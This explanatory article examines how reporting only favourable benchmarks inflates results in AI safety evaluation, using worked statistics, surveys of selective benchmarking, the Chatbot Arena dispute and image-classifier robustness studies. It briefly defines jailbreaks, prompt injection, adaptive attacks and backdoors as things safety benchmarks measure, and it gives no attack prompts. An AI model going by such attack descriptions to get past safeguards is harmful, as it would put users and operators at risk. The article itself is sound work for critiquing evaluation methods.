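# Reporting the best benchmark or all of them: selection effects in AI safety evaluation

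## What it means to report the best benchmark

To show that a new method makes AI systems safer, researchers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models or methods. Many safety benchmarks exist, and a method that does well on one may do poorly on another. Benchmark selection means that researchers report only some of the benchmarks on which they tested a method, or could have tested it, for whatever reason. Even if all the reported results are correct, a reader who takes them as typical will think better of the method than the full set of results would justify.

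In an invented example, a research group builds a defence for a chatbot. A defence is any method meant to make an AI system safer or harder to misuse, such as safety training, a filter or the removal of knowledge. The group runs five benchmarks on the chatbot, first without the defence and then with it, and records the attack success rate. This is the share of attack attempts that get past the safeguards, so a lower rate is better for the defender.

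| Benchmark | Attack success rate without the defence | Attack success rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 4% |
| B | 58% | 21% |
| C | 71% | 39% |
| D | 49% | 33% |
| E | 55% | 48% |
| Average | 59% | 29% |

The group could write this abstract:

> We present a defence that cuts the attack success rate on Benchmark A, a widely used test, from 62% to 4%.

Or it could write this one:

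> We present a defence that cuts the average attack success rate on five benchmarks from 59% to 29%. With the defence in place, the rate ranges from 4% to 48%.

Both statements are true, but a company that read only the first would expect one attack in 25 to succeed. If the attacks it faces look like those in Benchmark E, nearly half will succeed.

### The measures and the tests

An attack success rate has several moving parts, which *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) sets out formally. A safety benchmark is a list of pairs. Each pair holds a goal g (a plain harmful request) and an attack prompt p (a reworking of that request meant to get past the safeguards). The model M answers the prompt. A judge J, often another language model, then compares the answer with the goal and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Over n pairs:

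attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(gᵢ, M(pᵢ))

A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks that were not written with the defence under test in mind. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that defence. A defence can stop every attack on a static list and still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

A detector that flags every input stops every attack but is useless, so defences that work by detection need measures beyond the share of attacks they stop. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, a detector can have a high AUC and still flag too many harmless inputs at the threshold an operator would need in practice.

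Eight benchmarks come up often in work on language models. Several concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training is meant to make it refuse. The last three concern unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model.

- **AdvBench** tests whether a model complies with 520 harmful instructions, which, as *Behind the Mask* (2025) observes, tend to state their harmful intent openly.
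- **HarmBench** is a standard procedure for automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), with 18 attack methods and 33 models by the count in *TeleAI-Safety* (2025).
- **JailbreakBench** pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones.
- **StrongREJECT** scores how useful an answer to a forbidden request would be to the person asking, and not only whether the model refused.
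- **AgentDojo** tests whether an AI agent that uses tools obeys instructions which an attacker has hidden in the data it reads, an attack known as prompt injection.
- **WMDP** asks 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security; successful unlearning lowers the model's accuracy.
- **TOFU** tests whether a model can forget some of 200 fictitious authors, after training on 20 questions and answers about each.
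- **MUSE** tests whether a model can forget news articles or books. As *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes it, the scoring covers verbatim text, factual knowledge and whether an outsider can still tell that the text was in the training data.

A benchmark's name doesn't always tell readers which questions were used. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports WMDP results for only the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions, which make up 3,260 of the 3,668. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a 50-item subset of AdvBench for most of its main experiments. Both papers disclose this, but a reader who sees only the benchmark's name in an abstract would not know. Scores from different benchmarks also don't measure the same quantity. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that existing jailbreak benchmarks differ in how they define harm, build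 attacks, choose systems to test and score the answers.

### How selection happens

The most direct way to report the best benchmark is to run many tests and publish only the good results. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes researchers who show only what their method "shines at" and leave out unsuccessful experiments, often to avoid negative reviews. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), the maintainers of a large public collection of time-series datasets do this on purpose. They present a vacuous method of their own and report only twenty datasets on which it beats the standard comparison, so the method appears to win every time even though every figure is true. They also quote published papers that used a subset of the archive without explaining why, and concede that they cannot tell whether the subset was chosen for its results or on a whim.

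Selection can also happen among methods on a single benchmark. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between anonymous models. It reports that submitting several versions during anonymous testing and keeping the best one tends to favour large companies.

Tuning is a less visible form of selection. A group that checks each new version of its defence against Benchmark A, and keeps whatever improves the score, ends up with a defence fitted to Benchmark A. If the paper then reports A, the group has reported its best result without ever discarding a worse one. Dehghani and colleagues give the worst case from statistical theory: a developer who has seen the scores of i − 1 earlier models on a test set of N items can gain an edge on that set of the order of √(i/N), with no matching gain on new items. For the same number of earlier models,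 the possible edge on 50 items is about 3.2 times the edge on 520. Overfitting seems to be milder in practice. They cite studies of popular datasets and of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions that found much less of it than the theory permits. But they also cite work showing that overfitting is harder when there are many answer classes. A pass/fail safety label has only two, so the milder results may not carry over to a short list of attacks.

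Teams often use a benchmark such as AdvBench by custom rather than by choice, because the last ten papers used it and a reviewer will ask for it if they don't. *DataFinder* (2023) found that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used any public dataset used at least one of that field's five most popular. When authors must all use the same test, they cannot each pick a flattering one. But bias still builds up across the field, because methods that suit the customary benchmark get published and extended, while methods that would have done better elsewhere drop out. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of this in unlearning, where heavy reliance on one benchmark may produce models optimised for the test rather than for actual forgetting.

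Publication also favours clear wins. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) notes that a paper on a new method is hard to publish if the method does not beat its competitors. It cites a 2013 survey by Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster of articles in seven computational-science journals, in which authors who introduced a method very often found that it performed best and never concluded against it. This selection can occur even when authors report all their results. Suppose five groups each test the invented defence on a different benchmark, and journals accept only the paper from the group that got 4%. The literature would then contain only the result on Benchmark A, although every group reported everything it did.

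Authors can select more than the benchmark. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) identifies each of its measurements by the target model, attack, defence, dataset, judge and access setting (how much of the model the attacker can see). Changing any of these can change the result. *TeleAI-Safety* alone offers 19 attack methods and 19 ways of judging the answers, which makes 361 combinations for one defence on one model. The choice of metric can also change how methods rank. Dehghani and colleagues mention recommender systems whose order reversed when researchers switched from one common metric to another, and in drug discovery *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found that the winner depended on which summary statistic the reader saw. A defence also looks better when its baseline, the rival method or undefended model it is compared with, is weak.

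Some of these choices have good reasons. In one set of analyses, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* concentrates on a model with a starting attack success rate of 14%, because several other models were already above 80%, which left little room to see a change. The choice is sensible and the paper explains it, but it also means that the result comes from a model on which the effect shows clearly.

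*Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a guideline for algorithm research, says that researchers must not choose benchmarks to show a new idea beating older ones. This is sound advice for authors, but readers cannot check a motive, and selective choices distort results with or without one. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) uses "cherry-picking" for both deliberate and random choices.

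### Leaked data, weak attacks and invalid tests

In benchmark selection, each reported number is correct. In the invented table, 4% is the correct result for Benchmark A, and the mistake is to expect 4% on other benchmarks. Other faults can also make a defence look better than it is, and reporting more benchmarks may not fix them.

Leakage makes the score itself unreliable. If the defence's training data contained items from Benchmark A, the defence may recognise those items without having learned anything that helps against new ones. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists such contamination among the recurring complaints in about 100 critiques of benchmarking from 2014 to 2024. Evaluators can check for it by writing new items of the same kind and seeing whether the defence scores as well on them.

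Publishing every row of the table would not correct for weak attacks. All five benchmarks could be static attack sets, in which case the full results could still mislead a company whose attackers adapt. Most safety benchmarks are of this kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and classed 170 (81%) as tests of risks known in advance, mostly with predetermined triggers such as fixed jailbreak prompts. Only an adaptive attack on the defence itself can show whether it withstands attackers who adapt.

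A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which ignore how severe a failure is and how often the situation arises. To show why frequency matters, they use Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate and toxicity prompts, which looks like nearly the same level of safety. But the expected rate of unsafe answers, weighted by how often real users send such prompts, is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. More refusal benchmarks would not reveal that difference, because they don't measure how often users send each kind of prompt.

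### How common selective benchmarking is

The most careful count comes from systems security, an older neighbouring field that protects ordinary software from attack. Its defences usually slow programs down, so researchers measure the slowdown on a benchmark suite. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 50 defence papers from the field's four leading venues, 16 from 2010 and 34 from 2015. Two readers independently checked every paper for 22 faults in six groups: selective benchmarking, mishandling of results, wrong benchmarks, improper comparisons, omissions and missing information. They disagreed on 8 of the 50 papers and settled those by discussion. The selective benchmarking group contained three faults, and the number of papers counted varies by fault because not every fault could occur in every paper.

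| Selective benchmarking fault | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Not measuring a slowdown that the defence could cause | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Using part of a benchmark suite without proper justification | 28 of 42 (67%) |
| Testing too narrow a range of settings | 7 of 48 (15%), counting unclear cases |
| At least one of these | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The 67% most closely matches benchmark selection, while the 80% also includes authors who never measured slowdown. Running only part of a suite can mislead because results vary widely within it. Eighteen of the papers used SPEC CPU, a standard collection of programs, and the slowdown from a single defence often differed at least tenfold between the best program and the worst. In four papers, the authors dropped some of the programs without mentioning it and still gave an overall figure. The readers were lenient when authors had a technical reason for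 leaving programs out, such as a prototype that could not handle programs in a certain language.

Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating and attributed most of the faults to inattention, so their word "crime" is hyperbole. Unjustified subsetting appeared in 4 of 9 papers in 2010 and 24 of 33 in 2015, but the samples are too small to establish a rise. The survey is also dated and mostly about speed. It comes closest to addressing the selection of attacks when it notes that in five papers the authors chose the vulnerabilities for their tests unsystematically. Still, unjustified subsetting passed peer review at the best venues in security, a field that specializes in adversaries.

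Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for defences of language models. The closest later count concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can later trigger. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) reviewed backdoor-defence papers from nine conferences and found that most tested on three datasets, rarely on more than six, and usually against one to five attacks. These counts leave out anything that was tried but not reported, so they show how much room there is for selection but not how much took place. By December 2024, *SafetyPrompts* (2024) listed 144 open datasets for language-model safety, of which the developers of 29 leading models had used 14 in their release reports. In time-series forecasting, where three to six datasets are also the norm, Roque and colleagues found that being free to choose any four datasets was enough to present 46% of the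 methods they compared as the best.

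## How much the choice of benchmark can inflate a result

In the invented table of five benchmarks, the defence lowered the attack success rate by 58 points on Benchmark A and by an average of 30 points across all five. The 28-point difference is the selection inflation, the amount by which the best result exceeds the average. Its likely size depends on how many benchmarks the group could choose from and how widely the results vary. The source of that variation determines whether a later test will reveal the inflation.

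### The expected best of several results

Suppose a group tests a method on K benchmarks. The gain it measures on benchmark j is

yⱼ = μ + bⱼ + eⱼ

μ is the method's average gain over all benchmarks of the kind. The term bⱼ is positive if the method suits benchmark j and negative if it doesn't, and it stays the same when the test is repeated. Its standard deviation τ, the between-benchmark spread, measures how much a method's true effect varies across benchmarks. The term eⱼ is noise that changes from run to run, such as randomness in a model's answers or a judge's occasional mistakes, and its standard deviation is σ.

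The luck of which prompts a benchmark contains is part of bⱼ, since the prompts don't change between runs. This luck matters most for short benchmarks. If the true attack success rate is 30%, the measured rate typically misses it by about 6.5 points on 50 random prompts and by 2 points on 520. Short benchmarks are therefore more likely to produce the extreme result.

If both terms are independent and follow a normal distribution, the results have standard deviation s = √(τ² + σ²), and

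expected best result = μ + c(K) × s

where c(K) is the expected largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. To find it, write Φ(x) for the chance that one draw falls below x, and φ(x) for the bell curve itself. All K draws fall below x with probability Φ(x) to the power K. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its mean is

c(K) = K × ∫ x Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

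*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a general integral for the expected value of the largest of K normal draws, the second largest, and so on. For two standard normal draws, the expected maximum is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.56. For larger K, a computer can evaluate the integral.

For example, suppose a method improves scores by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between benchmarks and 3 points from noise. The standard deviation of its results is then √(64 + 9), or about 8.5 points.

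| Benchmarks to choose from | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 18.0 points |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few benchmarks. Going from one benchmark to five adds 9.9 points, and going from five to ten adds another 3.2. A group that tried five benchmarks and reported only the best result could easily present a 2-point improvement as a 12-point one.

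The same formula gives a rough check on the invented table. The five gains there have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the best should exceed the average by about 23. It exceeded the average by 28, which is unremarkable for five numbers. Real attack success rates cannot fall below zero and need not follow a bell curve, so the formula can only roughly estimate the inflation, not correct for it exactly.

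Selection can inflate the best score even when all the models are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyzes this case by following the models' running scores. It calculates how much one more step adds, on average, to the leading score beyond what it adds to a typical model's. This amount is zero for a single model and can't be negative for several, because another model can overtake when the leader has bad luck. The winner's expected advantage is the sum of these amounts and comes entirely from selection.

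### Why a rerun does not expose the selection

Suppose the group in the worked example publishes its best result, 11.9 points, and a second team repeats the test on the same benchmark. The original result was inflated by 9.9 points, partly because the benchmark suited the method and partly because the noise was lucky. On average, each source contributes to the inflation in proportion to its variance, so the benchmark accounts for 64/73 of it, or 88%. The repeat test has fresh noise, so 1.2 points of the inflation disappear and 8.7 remain. The second team can expect about 10.7 points and will probably report a successful replication.

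A third team that tries a new benchmark can expect a result of 2 points, but its actual result could fall almost anywhere from −15 to 19. This range is called a prediction interval, and the later section on reporting discusses it.

The result of the rerun depends on how much of the scatter is spread and how much is noise. The three methods below all have an average gain of 2 points and nearly the same total scatter, so their reported best-of-five results look similar.

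| Between-benchmark spread | Noise | Best of five | Rerun on the same benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Rerunning the same benchmark guards against lucky noise, so it would immediately expose the problem in the bottom row. It does almost nothing to correct for choosing a benchmark that gives unusually favorable results, and in the top row it would increase confidence in a misleading number.

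More careful measurement has the same limit. If the group in the top row averaged nine runs on every benchmark, the noise would fall from 3 points to 1, but the expected best would only fall from 11.9 to 11.4. Error bars from repeated runs measure only this noise. A paper could correctly report an error of 3 points on its 11.9-point result, but a reader who wants to use the method elsewhere faces an uncertainty nearly three times as large.

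### What significance tests catch

Researchers often guard against luck with a significance test. At the 5% level, a method with no effect on any benchmark passes one test 5% of the time. Over five independent tests, its chance of at least one "significant" win is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

or 23%. With ten tests the chance is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%.

This calculation understates the problem because it assumes that a method with no average effect has no effect on any benchmark. Suppose instead that a method's average gain is zero but its effect varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 8 points, again with noise of 3. To pass the test, it needs a measured gain of about 4.9 points. It has a 28% chance of reaching this on any one benchmark and an 81% chance of reaching it at least once in five. Requiring the 1% level, a common correction for five tests, only lowers the 81% to 69%.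 Most of these wins reflect real improvements on those benchmarks rather than chance, but the method does about as much harm on others that the paper may not mention.

### Benchmarks that resemble each other

So far the benchmarks have been independent, but many safety benchmarks share sources or copy each other's format. A defence that does well on one list of openly harmful requests will probably do well on another. If the results on any two benchmarks have correlation ρ, part of each result is common to all of them. The common part raises or lowers every result together, so it gives the group nothing to choose between. Only the remainder matters for selection, and the expected inflation becomes

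c(K) × s × √(1 − ρ)

In the worked example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 9.9 points to 7.0, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 4.4. If the five benchmarks were identical, there would be no inflation.

But similar benchmarks also make the full set of results less informative. If five benchmarks have pairwise correlations of 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of 1.7 independent ones. A group could report all five and still overestimate its method, because the method may suit something the benchmarks have in common. A small gap between the best result and the average can therefore mean either that the method works broadly or only that the benchmarks are nearly the same test.

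### Choosing the datasets

The clearest measurements of these effects come from outside AI safety, in fields where researchers could score many methods on many datasets and then check how reporting only selected datasets would have changed the results.

Roque and colleagues tested 13 forecasting methods, from textbook formulas to neural networks, on 13 datasets (their table lists 14). They ranked the methods by percentage error on different subsets of the datasets and looked for the subsets on which each method ranked highest. With three datasets, more than 54% of the methods could be presented as the best and 92% as one of the top three. With four datasets, the figures were 46% and 77%. Even with six, 77% of the methods could be presented as one of the top three. The risk of identifying the wrong method as the best was about 40% lower with six datasets than with three, according to the paper's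 abstract.

Some methods gained far more than others from a careful choice of datasets. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A selection of five datasets could make Informer look best, and a selection of six could do the same for TCN. In those selections, both ranked above NHITS, a network that tied for the best median rank over the full collection. ETS, a classical method with an equally good median, varied much less. A reader who saw only the selected results could not have told which methods were dependable.

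These worst-case figures show that a flattering subset exists, not how often authors look for it or find it. The model suggests that a paper reporting four benchmarks isn't necessarily much more trustworthy than a paper reporting one, if the four were chosen from a larger pool. With 13 independent benchmarks available, the average of the best three lies 1.23 standard deviations above the true average, the best four 1.07 and the best six 0.81. For the method with a true average gain of 2 points, that means reporting gains of 12.5, 11.2 or 8.9 points. The best four of 13 would mislead a reader almost as much as the single best of five.

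*The UCR Time Series Archive* gives the full results for its deliberately vacuous method. The task was to classify time series such as heartbeats or the outlines of leaves. The standard baseline gave each test series the label of the most similar series in the training data. The "new" method did the same after removing the first quarter of every series.

On the twenty chosen datasets, this lowered the error rate by between 0.8 and 6.8 points, and by 2.7 on average. On all 85 datasets then in the archive, it won on 19 and drew or lost on 66. The maintainers counted only gains of at least one point as wins, which excludes the 0.8-point gain. The losses also tended to be larger than the wins, with accuracy falling by 23 points on one dataset.

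Rerunning the twenty experiments would not have exposed the problem. The archive fixes which series are for training and which are for testing, and the classifier has no random element, so a rerun would reproduce the twenty wins exactly. The problem is visible only in the results on the other 65 datasets.

The maintainers agree that readers of a real paper would presumably notice that deleting a quarter of the data is strange. They worry about methods that sound reasonable but have the same pattern of results, slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most. From about 2006 to 2011, they gave access to the archive to researchers who informally promised to test on every dataset, but some still tested on only a few.

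### Choosing the analysis

A group can use every dataset it has and still select, because it must also decide how to score and combine the results. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much these decisions matter. They started from an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, which used 18 datasets, and varied four choices:

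- **Datasets:** all 18, or one of eight groups of 8 to 10 datasets that shared a characteristic, such as many patients or few.
- **Performance measure:** one that scores the predicted probabilities, or one that scores only whether the patients are in the right order of risk.
- **Missing results:** four ways to fill the gap when a method failed to produce an answer.
- **Overall ranking:** four ways to combine the results, such as the mean, the median or the number of datasets on which a method came first.

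Together these make 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 analyses of the same experiments. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four more reached second. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is a baseline that uses no information about the individual patient, and even it could reach third. Ten of the methods could also come last or joint last. A careful researcher could defend most of the individual options, so selecting a favorable analysis would not necessarily produce one that looks odd.

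Researchers are unlikely to run all 288 analyses in search of a good one, and Nießl and colleagues assume that very few set out to cheat, so they also simulated a milder process. Starting from the original study's settings, an imaginary researcher goes through the four choices one at a time and keeps whichever option is best for a favoured method. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 methods needed at most two changes. A researcher could make two such changes in good faith, each for a plausible reason, without realising that they were searching for a better result.

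Of the four choices, the performance measure and the datasets changed the rankings most, and the treatment of missing results changed them least. Fixing the measure and the datasets removed much of the variation. This fits the formula for correlated benchmarks, since 288 analyses of the same experiments leave far less room for selection than 288 independent tests would.

One method, which used only clinical information a doctor would already have, came first or second in about half of the analyses, so the exercise did not show that every ranking is arbitrary. A reader who saw the whole distribution would learn that this method usually does well, which no single ranking could have established.

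### Choosing among versions of a model

Selection inflates results in the same way when a company tests many versions of a model on one benchmark and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* studied this on the Chatbot Arena ranking. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time, ignoring ties, and a 50-point lead means about 57%.

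The paper found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. The researchers could not see those versions' scores, so they estimated the benefit of testing many versions with a statistical model much like the one above. In this model, each version's score is the sum of the company's average, the version's true difference in quality from that average, and noise from the limited number of votes. After 3,000 votes, the noise has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points.

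If 50 versions are identical, the paper's formula puts the highest score about 18 points above their true score. The formula's approximation, √(2 ln K), is too high at these numbers, and the exact constant gives about 14. If the versions' true quality varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the paper puts the benefit of picking the best at about 56 points, and the exact constant gives 47. Extra votes would reduce only the part of the benefit that comes from noise.

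The figure that drew the most attention comes from a summary in the paper, which says that testing just ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. But the main text and an appendix give about 50 points for twenty versions. The two figures can't describe the same situation, because a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between their scores, while a gain of 50 from twenty requires about 27. The lower figure is explained more fully, but the researchers had to assume the spread of scores for both.

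The leaderboard's operators made this objection themselves in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They call the variance in the simulation arbitrary and say the 100-point plot had nothing to do with real Arena data. They estimate the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expect it to fall to zero as new users vote. They also deny that large companies get special treatment, and say any developer may test as many versions as the system has room for.

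Their 11 points are close to the estimate for identical versions, and their argument is right about noise. The disagreement is mostly about the true differences between versions. LMArena regards these as real improvements, since a company that finds and releases its best version gives users a better model. This seems correct for people who use the model as Arena voters do, but it is less clear that the advantage carries over to other uses. A version may have ranked first because it suits the Arena's voters and their questions. Collecting new votes on the same Arena wouldn't show this, just as rerunning a benchmark wouldn't show that it favors a particular model.

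One of the paper's experiments suggests that such specialised gains are easy to produce. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain on the Arena itself. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that the same change in training data can greatly improve a model's score on one benchmark without improving it on another.

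The researchers also ran a small live test. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. As LMArena points out, the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. But a company that may keep the higher score can still gain several places on the ranking from that noise. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate the usual benefit.

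Both sides have a stake in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it, as the paper discloses. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply on social media avoided the main issue, which was that companies could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. In its longer response, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. That should remove most of the luck from the published score, though readers will still not see how the withdrawn versions did.

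## Image classifiers: robustness that did not carry over to other datasets

The earliest well-documented case comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier gives it the wrong label. By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and some had tested theirs only on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

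### From digits to colour photographs

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors from seven papers. These detectors flag adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. Carlini and Wagner ran several of the detectors on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a harder set of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. The results below are for an attacker who doesn't know that a detector is in place, which is the easiest case for the defender.

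Two of the detectors relied on a neural network trained to tell altered images from clean ones. They caught at least 98% of the altered images on MNIST, but catching 70% on CIFAR-10 meant also flagging 40% of the clean images. The designers had never claimed that their detectors worked on CIFAR-10.

A third detector worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. It broke each image down into a set of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset, and looked for unusual activity in the patterns that normally vary least. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the original paper's result on MNIST and found that it depended on the blank border around each digit. The pixels there are almost always exactly zero, so the detector could pick up the faint traces that attacks left in them. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and on them the method found no difference between clean and altered images.

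A fourth detector used the network's internal representations to measure how closely an image resembled the training images of its class. It worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it scored the altered image as more typical than the original in 80% of cases.

One detector did better on the harder dataset, although others did worse. It checked whether the network's answer stayed the same when parts of the network were switched off at random. It caught 75% of the altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so a paper that reported only the MNIST result would have understated how well it worked.

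Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test on more than MNIST. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time being, but expected that researchers might need a harder dataset as defences improved, such as ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually divided into 1,000 categories.

### Artificial changes and natural ones

By 2020 researchers had many tests of an ImageNet classifier's robustness, most of which altered ordinary test photographs, for example by adding noise, blur, simulated fog or an adversarial change. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether classifiers that do well on these synthetic changes also do well on natural ones, meaning unaltered photographs collected in a different way. They tested 204 classifiers, 86 of them built for robustness, under 213 conditions.

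They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost 14 points where the first lost 5. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the ordinary models, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new photographs from a model's accuracy x on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

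ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − β(x)

On ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as ImageNet, the curve fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly. Among the remaining models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05, practically zero, with effective robustness to adversarial changes. Some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than others, but none did so consistently.

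The main exception was training on much more data, but this helped only a little. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One model trained on 300 million images gained no effective robustness.

Models trained to resist adversarial changes had mixed results on video. Taori and colleagues took short runs of nearly identical frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. On one of the two video datasets, these models did 6.7 points better on average than expected from their standard accuracy. But their standard accuracy was low, and they scored 8.5 points lower than comparable models without this training.

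### No method helped on every dataset

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) built four new datasets to test whether any known method helps with every kind of natural change. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects, such as cartoons, sculptures and embroidery. In StreetView StoreFronts, classifiers train on 2019 photographs of North American shopfronts and are tested on photographs from other years, from an older camera or from France. DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothing. The fourth dataset has 1,000 photographs that are blurry by accident.

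The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50, a standard network, with and without additions. The first four additions train the network on distorted copies of its images. The fifth pretrains it on about ten times as many labelled images.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-R | Error on French shopfronts | Score on changed clothing images (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% | 56.7% | 55.1 |
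| Speckle noise | 62.1% | 57.4% | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5% | 59.3% | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9% | 55.4% | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 59.1% | 56.3 |
| More training data | 62.8% | not tested | 58.3 |

DeepAugment, the paper's own new method, had the lowest error of any single method on ImageNet-R, and combining it with AugMix lowered the error further, to 53.2%. But DeepAugment did worse than standard training on both French and North American shopfronts, so the problem was with shopfronts in general, not only with the move to France. If Hendrycks and colleagues had published only the ImageNet-R results, DeepAugment would have looked like a general improvement. They published all three sets of results and concluded that no method they tested helped consistently.

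They also disputed the findings of Taori and colleagues. Every method that helped with artificial corruptions also helped with the accidentally blurry photographs, and several helped on ImageNet-R, so gains on synthetic tests can carry over to real images. Taori and colleagues had already said that particular synthetic tests might predict particular natural changes, and they too found a gain on ImageNet-R, where DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Training on distorted textures seems to help when the new images differ in texture, as artworks do, but to do little when they are just more photographs. Each paper's main conclusion depended partly on which natural datasets it used.

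The disagreement about extra data is harder to settle. Training on a billion Instagram images cut one larger network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Taori and colleagues count such gains as robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram is full of drawings and other artworks, which ImageNet's collectors had tried to exclude, so that network may have already trained on the kinds of images in ImageNet-R.

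### Specialised algorithms against plain training

In domain generalization, researchers train a classifier on several kinds of data, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and want it to work on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets with plain training, which minimises the error on all the training data together. In each run they held back one kind of data for testing. They gave every algorithm the same network, the same image processing and 20 random choices of settings for each test. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

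The table shows how many points of accuracy each algorithm gained or lost compared with plain training, which averaged 67.0%.

| Algorithm | Best of the seven datasets | Worst of the seven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | +1.1 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Mixup | +1.7 | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| MLDG | +0.7 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| MMD | +2.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| DANN | +1.3 | −2.8 | −0.6 |
| C-DANN | +0.8 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
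| IRM | +0.7 | −5.5 | −1.0 |
| DRO | +0.1 | −7.5 | −1.5 |

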